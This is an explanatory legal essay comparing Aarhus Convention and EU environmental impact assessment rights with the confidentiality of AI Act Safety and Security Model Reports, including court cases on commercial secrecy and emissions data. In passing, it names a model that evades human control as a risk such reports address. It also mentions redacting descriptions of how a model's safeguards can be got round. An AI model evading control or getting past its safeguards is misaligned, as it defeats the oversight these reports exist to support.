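# Public participation, Aarhus Convention rights and the confidentiality of AI model reports

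## Impact reports, Model Reports and the rights at issue

In an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a public authority learns how a proposed project, such as a chemical plant or a motorway, is likely to affect the environment, and hears from the public about it, before deciding whether to permit the project. The company that wants to build must write the central document, the EIA report. Since August 2025 the European Union has had a loosely similar document for artificial intelligence, the Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), in which a company behind one of the most capable AI models explains to the European Commission why the model's risks are acceptable. Authorities publish EIA reports and invite comments on them, whereas companies have to publish at most a summary of a Model Report, though they may publish more.

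### Who writes each report, and for which decision

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014) sets the EIA rules that every member state must put into its own law. It covers construction works, installations and other interventions in the landscape that are likely to have significant effects on the environment. Oil refineries, nuclear power stations and integrated chemical works always need an assessment. For a longer list of projects, including wind farms and smaller chemical plants, member states decide whether one is needed, either case by case or by setting thresholds.

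The "developer" is whoever applies for permission, or the public body that starts the project. The developer writes a report on the project's likely effects, the measures against them and the alternatives it studied, and submits it to the competent authority, which is the body the member state has put in charge. The authority examines the report and the comments it receives, writes a reasoned conclusion, and grants or refuses what the directive calls development consent, without which the developer may not build.

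The law governing AI is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. The Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider", a term that distinguishes it from the developer of a chemical plant. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

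The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model. In practice, classification depends largely on the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

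CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure against theft and intrusion. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

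The EU's Code of Practice sets out what a company should write down, which none of the above specifies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Providers that sign can follow the Code to show that they meet the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The experts who led the drafting of that chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would ever be subject to it. They also warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

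The Act binds everyone in its scope, but the Code binds only its signatories, who may withdraw at any time. Under Article 55, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, such a provider must report its measures to the AI Office, should explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta is the best-known example. CSET reported in July 2025 that the company had already announced that it would not sign the Code. Strictly speaking, then, only signatories file Model Reports, but other providers owe the AI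 Office an account of the same risks in a form that they largely choose themselves.

Providers write the Model Report under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. In it, the provider describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and justifies its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable. The provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim version with the core justification without delay.

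So the deadline for the full report can fall after the model is already on sale. That would make no sense for an EIA report, because the two documents serve different decisions. An EIA report supports an application that a public authority decides. The AI Office issues no permit, and a Model Report records a decision the provider has made itself and must describe how the provider made it.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may still order urgent interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement of the Act. Unless it does so, the provider may go ahead, whereas a developer has to wait for the competent authority's decision.

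### Disclosure, participation and review

The public's rights over EIA reports rest largely on the Aarhus Convention, which governments concluded in Aarhus, Denmark, in June 1998. The EU and all 27 member states are parties. The European Commission groups the treaty's guarantees into three rights. The right of access to information lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information it holds. The right of public participation lets people take part in environmental decisions before the authority makes them. The right of access to justice lets them ask a court or another independent body to check that the authority has respected the other two rights and environmental law in general.

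People discussing AI often use the word "transparency" to cover reading a document, influencing a decision and suing over it, which causes confusion because these are different things.

The *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), the treaty text published by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, allows people to request environmental information without stating an interest in it. The authority has one month to answer, or two if the request is large or complex. No request is needed for an EIA report, since the authority must make it available to the public concerned and put the relevant information online.

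Participation means that the public may comment before the decision and that the authority must take the comments into account, though it may reject all of them. Under the European Union's directive, people have at least 30 days to respond to an EIA report, while all options are still open. When the authority announces its decision, it must summarise the results of the consultation and explain how it dealt with them.

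The right to review lets people go to court over a refusal to release information or over the permitting decision itself. Anyone whose request for information an authority has refused or ignored can bring the first kind of challenge. To challenge a permit, a person needs a sufficient interest or, in some countries, an impaired right. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements qualify automatically. The court examines whether the decision was lawful in substance and procedure, but does not decide afresh whether, for example, a town needs a chemical plant.

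Any of the three can exist without the others. A provider that posts its whole Model Report on its website has disclosed it, but nobody has to consider the public's replies. An authority could consult the public on a two-page summary, which would allow some participation with very little disclosure. A judge can inspect a document that the public may not see, so a good reason for not publishing a passage is not necessarily a reason to withhold it from a court.

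Measured this way, the public's position on Model Reports is uneven. The Code calls for signatories to publish a summary under certain conditions. Anyone may also request the report itself from the Commission under the access-to-documents regulation (Regulation 1049/2001), which covers documents held by the EU institutions, subject to listed exceptions. If the Commission refuses, the requester may challenge the decision before the EU courts. The public has very little opportunity to participate. Signatories recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but they choose whom to engage. If the Commission moves towards a fine, its implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. A company that builds on the model and has lodged a complaint may express its views before the Commission closes the case. The articles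 on observations and access to the file give the general public no such opportunity. It is harder still to see how the public could seek the kind of review available to neighbours of a chemical plant, because there is no permit to challenge.

### Why the Convention does not ordinarily reach AI safety documents

The right of access under the Aarhus Convention depends on whether a public authority holds the information, so Model Reports are not excluded just because a private company writes them. Private companies write most EIA reports too. The Convention's definition of a public authority includes the institutions of an organisation such as the EU, and the Aarhus Regulation (Regulation 1367/2006) applies the Convention to them. The AI Office is therefore part of a body that the Convention already binds.

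The obstacle is the subject matter. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text, environmental information means information on:

- the state of elements of the environment, such as air, water, soil and biological diversity
- factors, such as substances, energy, noise and radiation, and activities or measures that affect those elements or are likely to
- human health and safety, so far as the state of the environment, or these factors acting through it, affects them

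The limit in the last item excludes most of a Model Report. A finding that a model helps people break into computer networks concerns safety, but the harm does not travel through air, water or soil. The same is true of manipulation, or of a model that evades human control. No clause in the Convention excludes AI by name; the exclusion follows from the definition and generally holds, though perhaps not for every page. The Code treats risks to the environment as one example that providers should consider, and a passage on that subject might qualify. The same argument seems strained for a passage on chemical weapons. A chemical attack poisons air and water, but the harm would depend on what an unknown criminal did with the model's help, and "likely to affect" is a demanding standard.

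The right to participate is even narrower. It applies to decisions on whether to permit listed activities, or other activities that may significantly affect the environment, and placing a model on the market does not involve such a permit.

AI's physical footprint is a different matter, because a data centre uses land, water and electricity like any other large building. The lists in the European Union's directive, as they stood in 2014, do not name data centres, but a data centre might fall under a broader heading such as industrial estate or urban development, and a power station built to supply one needs an EIA if its heat output is 300 megawatts or more. There is also a much stronger case for treating records of a model's energy consumption as environmental information than for treating a Model Report that way, since energy is one of the factors in the definition. However, environmental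 requirements for the buildings do not determine what the AI Act requires of the model. Anyone who argues that Model Reports should be as open as EIA reports is drawing an analogy and proposing what the law ought to be.

### Secrets and redactions

Neither system guarantees the public access to the full text. A trade secret is information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A chemical company's production recipe and an AI company's training method can both be trade secrets. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the Commission to treat as confidential any information, including trade secrets, that it obtains from providers of models with systemic risk.

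If an authority can redact the exempt information in a document, the Convention requires it to release the rest. Signatories send Model Reports to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. When a signatory later prepares the public summary, the European Commission's chapter allows redactions on two grounds: to avoid undermining safety or security measures, and to protect "sensitive commercial information". That phrase may well be wider than "trade secret". The safety and security ground does not depend on commercial value, so it could cover a description of how to get round a model's safeguards that would be dangerous to publish but worthless to a competitor.

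### The case for comparing them, and where it strains

Impact reports and Model Reports are comparable despite their legal differences because in both a company assesses its own project, whether a chemical plant it wants to open or a model it wants to sell. The company gains from a favourable assessment, while much of the harm from a wrong one would fall on people who had no part in writing it. Without presuming that developers lie, EIA law requires them to use competent experts and requires the authority to have enough expertise to check the work. It also lets outsiders examine the report, some of whom will know the local environment better than the developer or the authority.

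The AI Office and any outside evaluators the provider has brought in do most of the checking of a Model Report. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter were concerned about the AI Office's capacity and backed a call to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 staff. CSET argued that the limited duty to publish significantly reduces outside scrutiny of what providers do.

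The two cases differ in more than the missing permit, however. A plant has a site, and the people near it are fairly easy to identify as the "public concerned". A model on the EU market could affect almost anyone, which might mean that everybody should have a say or that nobody has a special claim to one. Plants also change slowly, whereas a provider has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. A 30-day consultation on each version would take up a good part of the time that version is current. The security problem is also more serious. The Convention already lets authorities withhold information whose disclosure would harm public security, and an EIA report can contain details useful to a saboteur. But a saboteur has to get to the plant, while someone who learns how a model's safeguards fail may be able to exploit the weakness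 from anywhere the model is available.

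## How environmental assessment became a public procedure, from 1985

Neighbours of a chemical plant gained their present rights over almost thirty years. In 1985 European law let them read what the developer had submitted and express an opinion, and left most of the rest to national governments. Published reasons, access to a court and a minimum consultation period came later, partly because of the Aarhus Convention.

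### From the 1985 directive to the 2014 revision

*Council Directive 85/337/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1985) was the first environmental assessment law to bind all the member states. The Council gave two main reasons for it in the preamble: preventing pollution at source was better than dealing with it afterwards, and differences between national assessment laws could distort competition in the common market. Member states had three years to comply.

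Article 6 of the 1985 directive required member states to make the application and the developer's information available to the public, and to give the public concerned the opportunity to express an opinion "before the project is initiated". Member states decided who counted as the public concerned, where people could read the papers, whether to hold an inquiry and how long each stage lasted. Authorities had to take the opinions into consideration, but had to publish reasons for a decision only if national law required it. The directive gave no right to go to court.

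Read literally, the words "before the project is initiated" allowed an authority to grant consent before consulting the public, as long as nobody had started building. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 8 of the same directive, which implied that the authority would receive the opinions during the consent procedure. The Council removed the doubt in 1997 by amending the directive so that the public could comment before the authority granted consent.

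In 1985 the ministers saw the public mainly as a source of facts. According to the directive's preamble, the people concerned might "supplement" the developer's information. The governments that negotiated the Aarhus Convention agreed in their own preamble that participation improves decisions, but they also added an argument from rights. Article 1, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's text, links the three Aarhus rights to a broader one: everyone, whether alive today or born later, should have surroundings good enough for their health and well-being.

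An authority that thinks it already has all the facts may see little point in consulting people whose only role is to supply facts. If those people have a right to take part, the authority has to consult them anyway.

The Convention entered into force on 30 October 2001, according to *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), an implementation guide from UNECE, the United Nations commission that oversees the treaty. The EU changed its own law before joining. In January 2003 the Parliament and the Council adopted Directive 2003/4/EC, on requests for environmental information held by national authorities. In May they adopted Directive 2003/35/EC, which rewrote the participation rules of the 1985 directive. The new directive specified what authorities must tell the public at the start, entitled people to comment while all options were still open, and gave the public concerned access to a court. The Council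 of the EU then approved the Convention on the Community's behalf in its *Council Decision of 17 February 2005* (2005). The two directives bind member states, and the Aarhus Regulation followed in 2006 for the EU's own institutions.

Lawmakers amended the 1985 directive three times before replacing it in 2011 with a single codified text, Directive 2011/92/EU, which added nothing new for the public. The 2014 revision set a 30-day minimum for consultation on the EIA report, where the earlier text had required only "reasonable time-frames". It also required authorities to put the information online and explain what they had done with the public's comments. An authority that was also the developer, such as a city building its own waste incinerator, had to separate the staff who promoted the project from those who judged it.

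The 1985 directive did not apply to projects serving national defence. Under the present text, member states may exempt such a project only if defence is its sole purpose and they conclude, case by case, that an assessment would harm that purpose.

### One chemical plant, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a plant that makes basic organic chemicals on an industrial scale, in several linked units, beside a river near the border with another member state. The European Union's directive requires an assessment for such a plant under point 6 of Annex I. For a smaller installation listed in Annex II, the authority might first have to decide whether to require one. It would have 90 days to decide, or longer in exceptional cases, and would have to publish its decision with reasons (Article 4).

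Before writing the EIA report, the company may ask the authority what the report should cover. The authority must then consult other public bodies with environmental or local responsibilities (Article 5(2)). It does not have to consult residents, so they may not hear of the study until its scope is settled.

The company's experts then write the report. It must describe the site, design and size of the plant, as well as the effects, the countermeasures and the alternatives (Article 5(1)). For a chemical works, the effects include those of a possible major accident (Article 3(2)). The company must also write a non-technical summary. Residents get it with the full report, so they can look up the data behind any sentence they doubt.

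Next the authority notifies the public, both electronically and by public notices or other suitable means (Article 6(2)). The notice has to tell people:

- that the company has applied for consent and that the project requires an assessment
- which authority will decide, and what decisions are possible
- when, where and how they can read the documents
- where to send comments or questions, and by when

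The authority makes the EIA report available, along with the main reports and advice it has already received, in accordance with national law (Article 6(3)). People must be able to find the relevant information online, through a central portal or other easily accessible points (Article 6(5)). They then have at least 30 days to comment on the EIA report (Article 6(7)), and the directive sets no maximum. National law determines whether they comment in writing, at a public inquiry or both.

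Because the plant might pollute the river downstream in the neighbouring country, Article 7 requires the authority to send that country a description of the project no later than it informs its own public. If that country wants to take part, its residents must also be able to comment before the authority decides.

If 400 people object to the plant and a fishing association submits a survey of spawning grounds that the company's experts missed, the authority must duly take this material into account (Article 8). It can ask the company for any further information it needs to reach a conclusion (Article 5(3)). It then writes a reasoned conclusion on the plant's significant effects. Because of the survey, it might impose a stricter limit on wastewater, require monitoring of fish stocks, or refuse consent.

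The authority could also grant consent against the wishes of all 400 objectors. Neither the directive nor the Convention gives the public a veto. Article 6(8) of the Convention requires authorities to take "due account" of the outcome of participation, and the Compliance Committee, which examines complaints that a party has breached the Convention, has confirmed that this does not require the local community's agreement. But an authority cannot collect comments and then ignore them. It needs to answer a survey showing that the report overlooked a spawning ground, though the number of objectors does not by itself determine the decision.

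Whether it grants or refuses consent, the authority must promptly inform the public and make the decision and its main reasons available (Article 9). A decision to grant consent must include the reasoned conclusion and any environmental conditions (Article 8a). Since the published reasons must cover the consultation, the fishing association can check whether anyone considered its survey. The authority must decide within a "reasonable period of time", but there is no fixed deadline.

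The last step is court review under Article 11. The fishing association can bring a case if it qualifies as an environmental organisation, and so can residents who have the interest or right that national law requires. They might argue that the authority consulted for only 20 days, or that its conclusion disregarded the spawning grounds. The procedure must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive". Winning may not stop the plant, because an authority that loses on a procedural point can often redo the step correctly and grant consent again.

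Public involvement can resume after a plant opens. Under Article 6(10) of the Convention, when an authority reconsiders or updates the operating conditions of an activity covered by the article, it must apply the participation rules again where appropriate. So the Convention's negotiators foresaw projects that change after approval, although they had factories in mind, not products that change every few months.

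### Requesting environmental information

The consultation on the plant is open for a limited time and concerns one decision, but anyone can request information under Article 4 of the Convention at any time, whether or not it relates to that decision. Someone who missed the consultation can ask for the plant's monitoring data five years later, and so can a journalist, a competitor or a student in another country. Article 3(9) forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile and, for organisations, by registered seat.

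Because applicants need not state an interest, they do not have to prove that pollution affects them, which they may be unable to do before they see the information. The authority also cannot favour applicants whose motives it likes. But it may charge a reasonable amount, and it may refuse a request that is "manifestly unreasonable" or too general.

Suppose a resident asks on 3 March for a study of the plant's wastewater. The authority has until 3 April at the latest to respond. The Convention allows a second month for large or complex requests, but the authority must tell the resident if it needs the extra time and give reasons. The resident can ask for a copy of the study itself, so a letter paraphrasing it would not be enough. If a different authority holds the study, the first one must either say so or pass the request on.

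Suppose the study runs to 60 pages, four of which describe the recipe for a catalyst. The Convention has exceptions for commercial confidentiality, public security and other interests, and one of them might protect those four pages. Under Article 4(6), the authority must still release the other 56 if it can separate them without revealing the recipe. The exceptions therefore cover only the sensitive passages when the rest can be separated. An official who wants to withhold the whole study has to explain why separation is impossible, which is harder than pointing to one sensitive page.

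A refusal must give reasons and explain how to seek review, and it must be in writing if the request was. Article 9(1) gives the resident access to a court or another independent body. If the review is by a court, the country must also offer a quick procedure, free or inexpensive, in which the authority reconsiders the refusal or an independent body reviews it. Without this procedure, many people would probably give up, because few requests are worth a lawsuit to the person making them.

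### Plans, policies and general rules

By the time a company applies to build a plant, a regional government may already have set aside the land for chemical industry, and a ministry may have fixed the limits on wastewater. Articles 7 and 8 of the Convention let the public take part in these earlier decisions, but with weaker rights than in the decision on the plant itself.

Article 7 of the Aarhus Convention covers plans and programmes relating to the environment. Authorities identify which members of the public may take part. They must provide the necessary information, allow enough time, involve the public early and take due account of the outcome. They do not have to follow the rest of the procedure for individual projects, which includes disclosing a list of documents and publishing a reasoned decision. For policies, governments need only "endeavour" to provide opportunities to participate,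 to the extent appropriate.

Article 8 concerns regulations and other generally applicable, legally binding rules that may significantly affect the environment. Governments must "strive to promote" participation while options are still open. They should publish drafts, allow enough time for comment, let people respond directly or through representative bodies, and take the results into account as far as possible. Because the duty is only to strive, a government that consults badly can still argue that it complied.

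Court review follows the same pattern. Article 9(2) guarantees it for decisions on individual projects, but for decisions under other provisions only where national law provides for it. The public therefore has its strongest rights over a single plant, although a general limit on wastewater may affect far more people. This is partly because a permit is decided at a definite time and affects identifiable neighbours. Governments were presumably also less willing to expose their rule-making to lawsuits.

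### Genetically modified organisms

Most of the Convention's participation rules are designed for activities at a specific site. They suit genetically modified organisms (GMOs) poorly, because a company can sell a modified seed across a continent and the seed can spread beyond the field where it is sown. In 1998 the negotiators could agree only on Article 6(11), under which countries apply the participation rules to the deliberate release of GMOs "to the extent feasible and appropriate".

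Governments agreed to replace this formula at a meeting in Almaty, Kazakhstan, on 27 May 2005. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005) needed ratification by three quarters of the parties and entered into force on 20 April 2025. It binds only parties that have accepted it. In *Statement by Astrid Schomaker, Executive Secretary of the Convention on Biological Diversity*, Schomaker (2025) congratulated the 33 parties that had ratified the amendment.

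Under the new Article 6 bis, those countries must provide for early and effective information and participation before they decide whether to permit the release of a GMO into the environment or its placing on the market. An annex sets out the procedure, and it limits secrecy in an unusually direct way. Countries may in no case treat the following as confidential:

- a general description of the organism, the applicant's name and address, the intended uses and, if appropriate, the location of the release
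- the methods and plans for monitoring the organism and for responding to an emergency
- the environmental risk assessment

The third item covers the whole environmental risk assessment, not just its conclusions or a summary. A seed company cannot keep secret the document that explains why releasing the organism is safe for the environment, even if competitors would learn something from it. It can still protect other commercial information, such as details of how it made the organism.

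The Convention's amendment on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is the closest it comes to the situation of an AI provider, because the amendment applies public participation to a technology and to placing a product on the market. This is only an analogy, since the amendment covers living organisms and depends on a decision to permit the product. The procedure is also weaker than the one for a chemical plant. Countries need only try to take due account of the public's views, and they may make exceptions, for instance for a GMO they have already approved for the market. Even so, the amendment undermines the claim that participation can work only for a physical site with neighbours.

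### The 2025 proposal to speed up assessments

As the Convention's reach grew, the EU began to reconsider how long its own procedure should take. On 10 December 2025, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments*, which would leave the directive in place and add deadlines that apply directly in every member state. The Commission argues that slow and uncertain permitting holds back power grids, housing, industry and other projects that Europe needs.

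| Step | Directive today | Commission's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether an Annex II project needs an assessment | 90 days, longer in exceptional cases | 60 days, or 45 for changes to existing projects |
| Opinion on what the EIA report should cover | No fixed limit | 30 days |
| Public consultation on the EIA report | At least 30 days | Between 30 and 90 days |
| Confirming that the developer's information is complete | No such step | 30 days after the consultations end |
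| Reasoned conclusion | No fixed limit | 90 days after that confirmation |

For the invented chemical plant, these limits add up to between 150 and 210 days from the start of the consultation to the reasoned conclusion, if the authority uses all its time and the company's information is complete. This does not include the time the company spends writing its report. In exceptional cases the authority could extend the deadlines by up to 30 days, and the proposal's wording seems to allow this for the consultation too.

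The 90-day cap would probably change little for an ordinary project, because authorities may already close a consultation after 30 days. It could matter for a very large plant, where residents need time to find an expert willing to read several thousand pages. Article 6 of the proposal may have a greater effect. It would let member states stop people from raising an argument in court that they had not raised during the administrative procedure, provided that the authority had released the necessary information early enough. A resident who overlooked a flaw during the consultation might then lose the chance to challenge it. The Commission itself took Germany to court over a restriction of this kind, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it breached the directive.

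Other parts of the proposal would help the public. Member states would have to keep assessment reports, related decisions and monitoring results available on a central online portal, subject to business secrecy and data protection. People could also follow each procedure's progress online. The Commission maintains that the Aarhus rights would remain intact, and Article 13 of the proposal restates them.

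The Commission cited urgency as its reason for not carrying out a formal impact assessment of its proposal to speed up environmental assessments. Its earlier call for evidence drew 56 contributions on permitting and environmental assessment. Thirty came from business associations, thirteen from individual businesses, and six from environmental and other non-governmental organisations. Many contributors wanted shorter procedures and fewer lawsuits. In *Reckless Risk-taking*, the environmental law organisation ClientEarth argues that some of the proposed measures are unnecessary for faster permitting or irrelevant to it, and would cause avoidable and irreversible environmental harm.

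In the proposal, the Commission also lists data centres and "AI gigafactories" among the strategic sectors that may need faster treatment. It considers that they fall within Annex II of the directive, so an assessment is not automatic.

National governments agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reports that they want an exhaustive list of strategic projects and that the Irish presidency hoped for a deal with the Parliament by the end of the year. The Parliament adopted its own position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions. Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments* records that the centre-right European People's Party and groups further to the right supported it, while the Socialists and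 the Greens voted against. The Council and the Parliament still have to negotiate a final text, so the 90-day cap remains a proposal.

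## Limits on secrecy in environmental law, 1999 to 2025

Environmental law has always allowed some secrecy. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States accepted that a chemical company can lose money if a rival reads its file, and that an attacker might learn something from a description of the worst accident its plant could have. The argument since then has been over how much of a document these reasons justify withholding, and whether the company, the authority or a court decides. The EU's courts have settled much of this for commercial secrets, mostly in disputes over pesticides. There is less case law on security, and officials have kept more discretion there.

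### What an authority may refuse

Article 4(4) of the Aarhus Convention lists eight interests that can justify refusing a request. One is the confidentiality of commercial and industrial information, and another covers international relations, national defence and public security. The rest include intellectual property, personal data, fair trials and the environment itself. The environmental exception allows an authority to withhold the location of a rare bird's nest to protect it from egg collectors.

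Officials can rely on one of these exceptions only if disclosure would "adversely affect" the interest it protects. For commercial confidentiality, a law must also protect the information in order to serve a legitimate economic interest. Officials have to read every exception narrowly and take account of the public interest in disclosure. Even when an exception applies, the Convention permits a refusal but does not require one.

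Directive 2003/4 also requires national authorities to weigh the two interests in every case. In the invented study of a plant's wastewater, the company could lose its lead over a competitor if the catalyst recipe were published, and people downstream would learn very little from it, so the authority could probably withhold the recipe. It could not use commercial confidentiality to withhold figures on how much of the catalyst ends up in the river, because that ground does not apply to information on emissions into the environment. The emissions rule has three versions, which differ in wording and scope.

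| Text | Wording | Grounds for secrecy that give way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aarhus Convention, Article 4(4)(d) | Authorities must disclose "information on emissions which is relevant for the protection of the environment" | Commercial and industrial confidentiality |
| Directive 2003/4, Article 4(2), for national authorities | No refusal "where the request relates to information on emissions into the environment" | Commercial and industrial confidentiality, confidential proceedings, personal data, the interests of people who supplied information voluntarily, and protection of the environment |
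| Aarhus Regulation, Article 6(1), for EU institutions | For information that "relates to emissions into the environment", an overriding public interest "shall be deemed to exist" | Commercial interests, including intellectual property, and inspections and audits, but not investigations |

For emissions data, lawmakers have already weighed the company's loss from disclosure against the public's gain, so an official who concludes that a document contains such data does not need to weigh them again.

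Public security does not appear in the last column for any of the three, so an authority may still refuse to release emissions data that it fears would help a saboteur. It must, however, read the exception narrowly and consider that the data concern emissions. Intellectual property cannot justify withholding emissions data when the Commission holds the document, because the access-to-documents regulation treats it as a commercial interest, but a national authority holding the same document may still weigh it against disclosure.

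### The landfill at Pezinok

In 2006 the planning office for the Bratislava region of Slovakia approved the site of a landfill. The developer, Ekologická skládka, then applied to the environment inspectorate for a permit to build and run it. In October 2007 the inspectorate invited comments within 30 days, but the siting decision was missing from the file. When residents of the town of Pezinok objected, the company gave the decision to the inspectorate but called it commercially confidential. The inspectorate agreed, withheld the document from the residents and issued the permit in January 2008. An appeal body published the siting decision for a month that spring and then confirmed the permit.

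Slovakia's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether commercial confidentiality could justify withholding a siting decision. It also asked whether, if not, publishing the decision at the appeal stage would remedy the earlier failure to disclose it.

In its *Judgment in Case C-416/10* (2013), known as *Križan*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the inspectorate could not refuse access to the siting decision on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The decision contained much of what residents needed in order to comment, including the landfill's effects, the conditions on the operator, the objections people had already raised and the authority's reasons for its choices. Because it was a public authority's own decision, it was also unlikely to contain a company's secrets. In the full text on InforMEA, an environmental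 law portal, the judges accepted that the reasons for such a decision might exceptionally include some confidential business information. That could justify removing a passage, but not withholding the whole document, as the inspectorate had done.

On the second question, the judges accepted that publication on appeal can repair the mistake, but only if every option is still open and the public can still influence the result. They left the Slovak court to decide whether the Pezinok case met these conditions. They also held that residents must be able to ask a court to suspend a disputed permit while the case continues, since otherwise a landfill could operate for years before a court ruled on whether its permit was lawful. Finally, they held that annulling an unlawful permit is not in itself an unjustified interference with the developer's property.

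*Križan* was an ordinary application of the commercial exception and did not depend on the emissions rule. The inspectorate erred by treating the document as confidential because the company had labelled it so. When a company asks for secrecy, the authority must examine the document itself.

### Pesticide tests and the meaning of "emissions"

Anyone who wants to sell a pesticide in the EU must submit a large file of tests to the authorities. The tests are expensive and a rival might use them, so manufacturers tend to resist publication. The Court of Justice decided an early case on this issue, C-266/09, in 2010. According to a summary on IPPT, a site that collects intellectual property rulings, the authority must grant access to information that relates to emissions even if a manufacturer's claim of trade secrecy is justified. The scope of the word "emissions" became the main issue in two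 cases that the Court decided together on 23 November 2016.

The first case began when Bijenstichting, a Dutch bee protection association, asked the Dutch pesticide board for 84 documents on products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. Bayer, which held many of the authorisations, objected on grounds of copyright and commercial confidentiality. The board first refused to release any of the documents. On appeal it agreed to release 35, including laboratory studies of the effects on bees and measurements of residues in soil, pollen, nectar and honey. It accepted that Bayer's intellectual property could still count against disclosure, but found that the public interest outweighed it. It withheld the other 49 because it thought they did not concern emissions. Bijenstichting and Bayer both sued, and the Dutch court asked the Court of Justice what the rule on emissions covered.

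The second case concerned glyphosate, one of the world's most widely used weedkillers. Greenpeace's Dutch branch and Pesticide Action Network Europe asked the European Commission for documents on glyphosate's original approval. The Commission released all but part of a draft assessment that Germany had written. The withheld part described the substance's detailed composition, its impurities and how companies made it. The General Court, which hears most challenges to EU institutions before any appeal, ruled for the associations in 2013, and the Commission appealed.

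Bayer, the German government and the Commission argued that "emissions" meant releases from industrial installations such as factories and power stations. The UNECE guide to the Convention gave them some support by pointing to a definition from industrial pollution law. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Bayer CropScience SA-NV, Stichting De Bijenstichting v College* (2016) that the guide could help to explain the Convention but was not binding. The Court found nothing in the Convention that limited emissions to those from industrial installations, and it reasoned that what farmers spray on fields matters just as much to the environment.

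They then distinguished foreseeable emissions from purely hypothetical ones. An emission counts if it has happened or is foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. Putting a product on the market does not generally prove that any of it will reach the environment. Pesticides are an exception because they are meant to be released into the environment.

Suppose the authorities allow farmers to apply at most 100 grams of a product per hectare. A study of what 100 grams does to a stream in the worst weather a farmer might realistically face would be information on emissions. A study of the effects of 2,000 grams would not, because nobody should expect that dose in a field. A study qualifies if the researchers set out to assess realistic releases or their effects, whether they worked outdoors or in a laboratory.

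The Dutch government had proposed limiting the rule further, to information on what a product releases, how much, when and where. But the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to medium- and long-term effects on the environment, such as harm to insects that the product is not meant to kill. People want to know what the release might do, and they could not learn that from a list of quantities.

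The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both cases, *Judgments in Cases C-673/13 P Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland* (2016), reports that the Court's rule also covers information that lets the public check whether the authority assessed the emissions correctly. This is probably the most far-reaching part of the two rulings, because it gives outsiders a claim to the evidence behind an official conclusion, where a narrower rule would have given them only the conclusion.

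Nevertheless, the Commission won its appeal. The General Court had required only that information relate to emissions "in a sufficiently direct manner", which the Court of Justice considered too loose. Almost anything in a pesticide file, including the manufacturing process, has some connection with what eventually reaches the soil. If any such link were enough, the commercial exception would have almost no use in environmental cases. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court, which rejected all the associations' remaining arguments in November 2018, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *European Court Denies Appeal to Disclose Testing Information related to Glyphosate Authorization*.

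Bayer and the German government had also argued that a broad emissions rule would violate the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and a World Trade Organization agreement that protects undisclosed test data. The Court of Justice answered that the law may limit these rights for a good reason, and that lawmakers had chosen to put environmental protection first for this one category of information. It considered the limits proportionate because a company can still keep data about hypothetical emissions confidential, along with anything in its file that does not concern emissions.

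The operative part, which FRA's *CJEU C‑442/14 / Judgment* (2016) reproduces, also helps companies on two procedural points. If an authority can separate the emissions data from the rest of a document, the emissions rule requires it to release only those data. A company that did not ask for confidentiality when it submitted its file may still object when somebody requests the file, although Bijenstichting had argued that this was too late.

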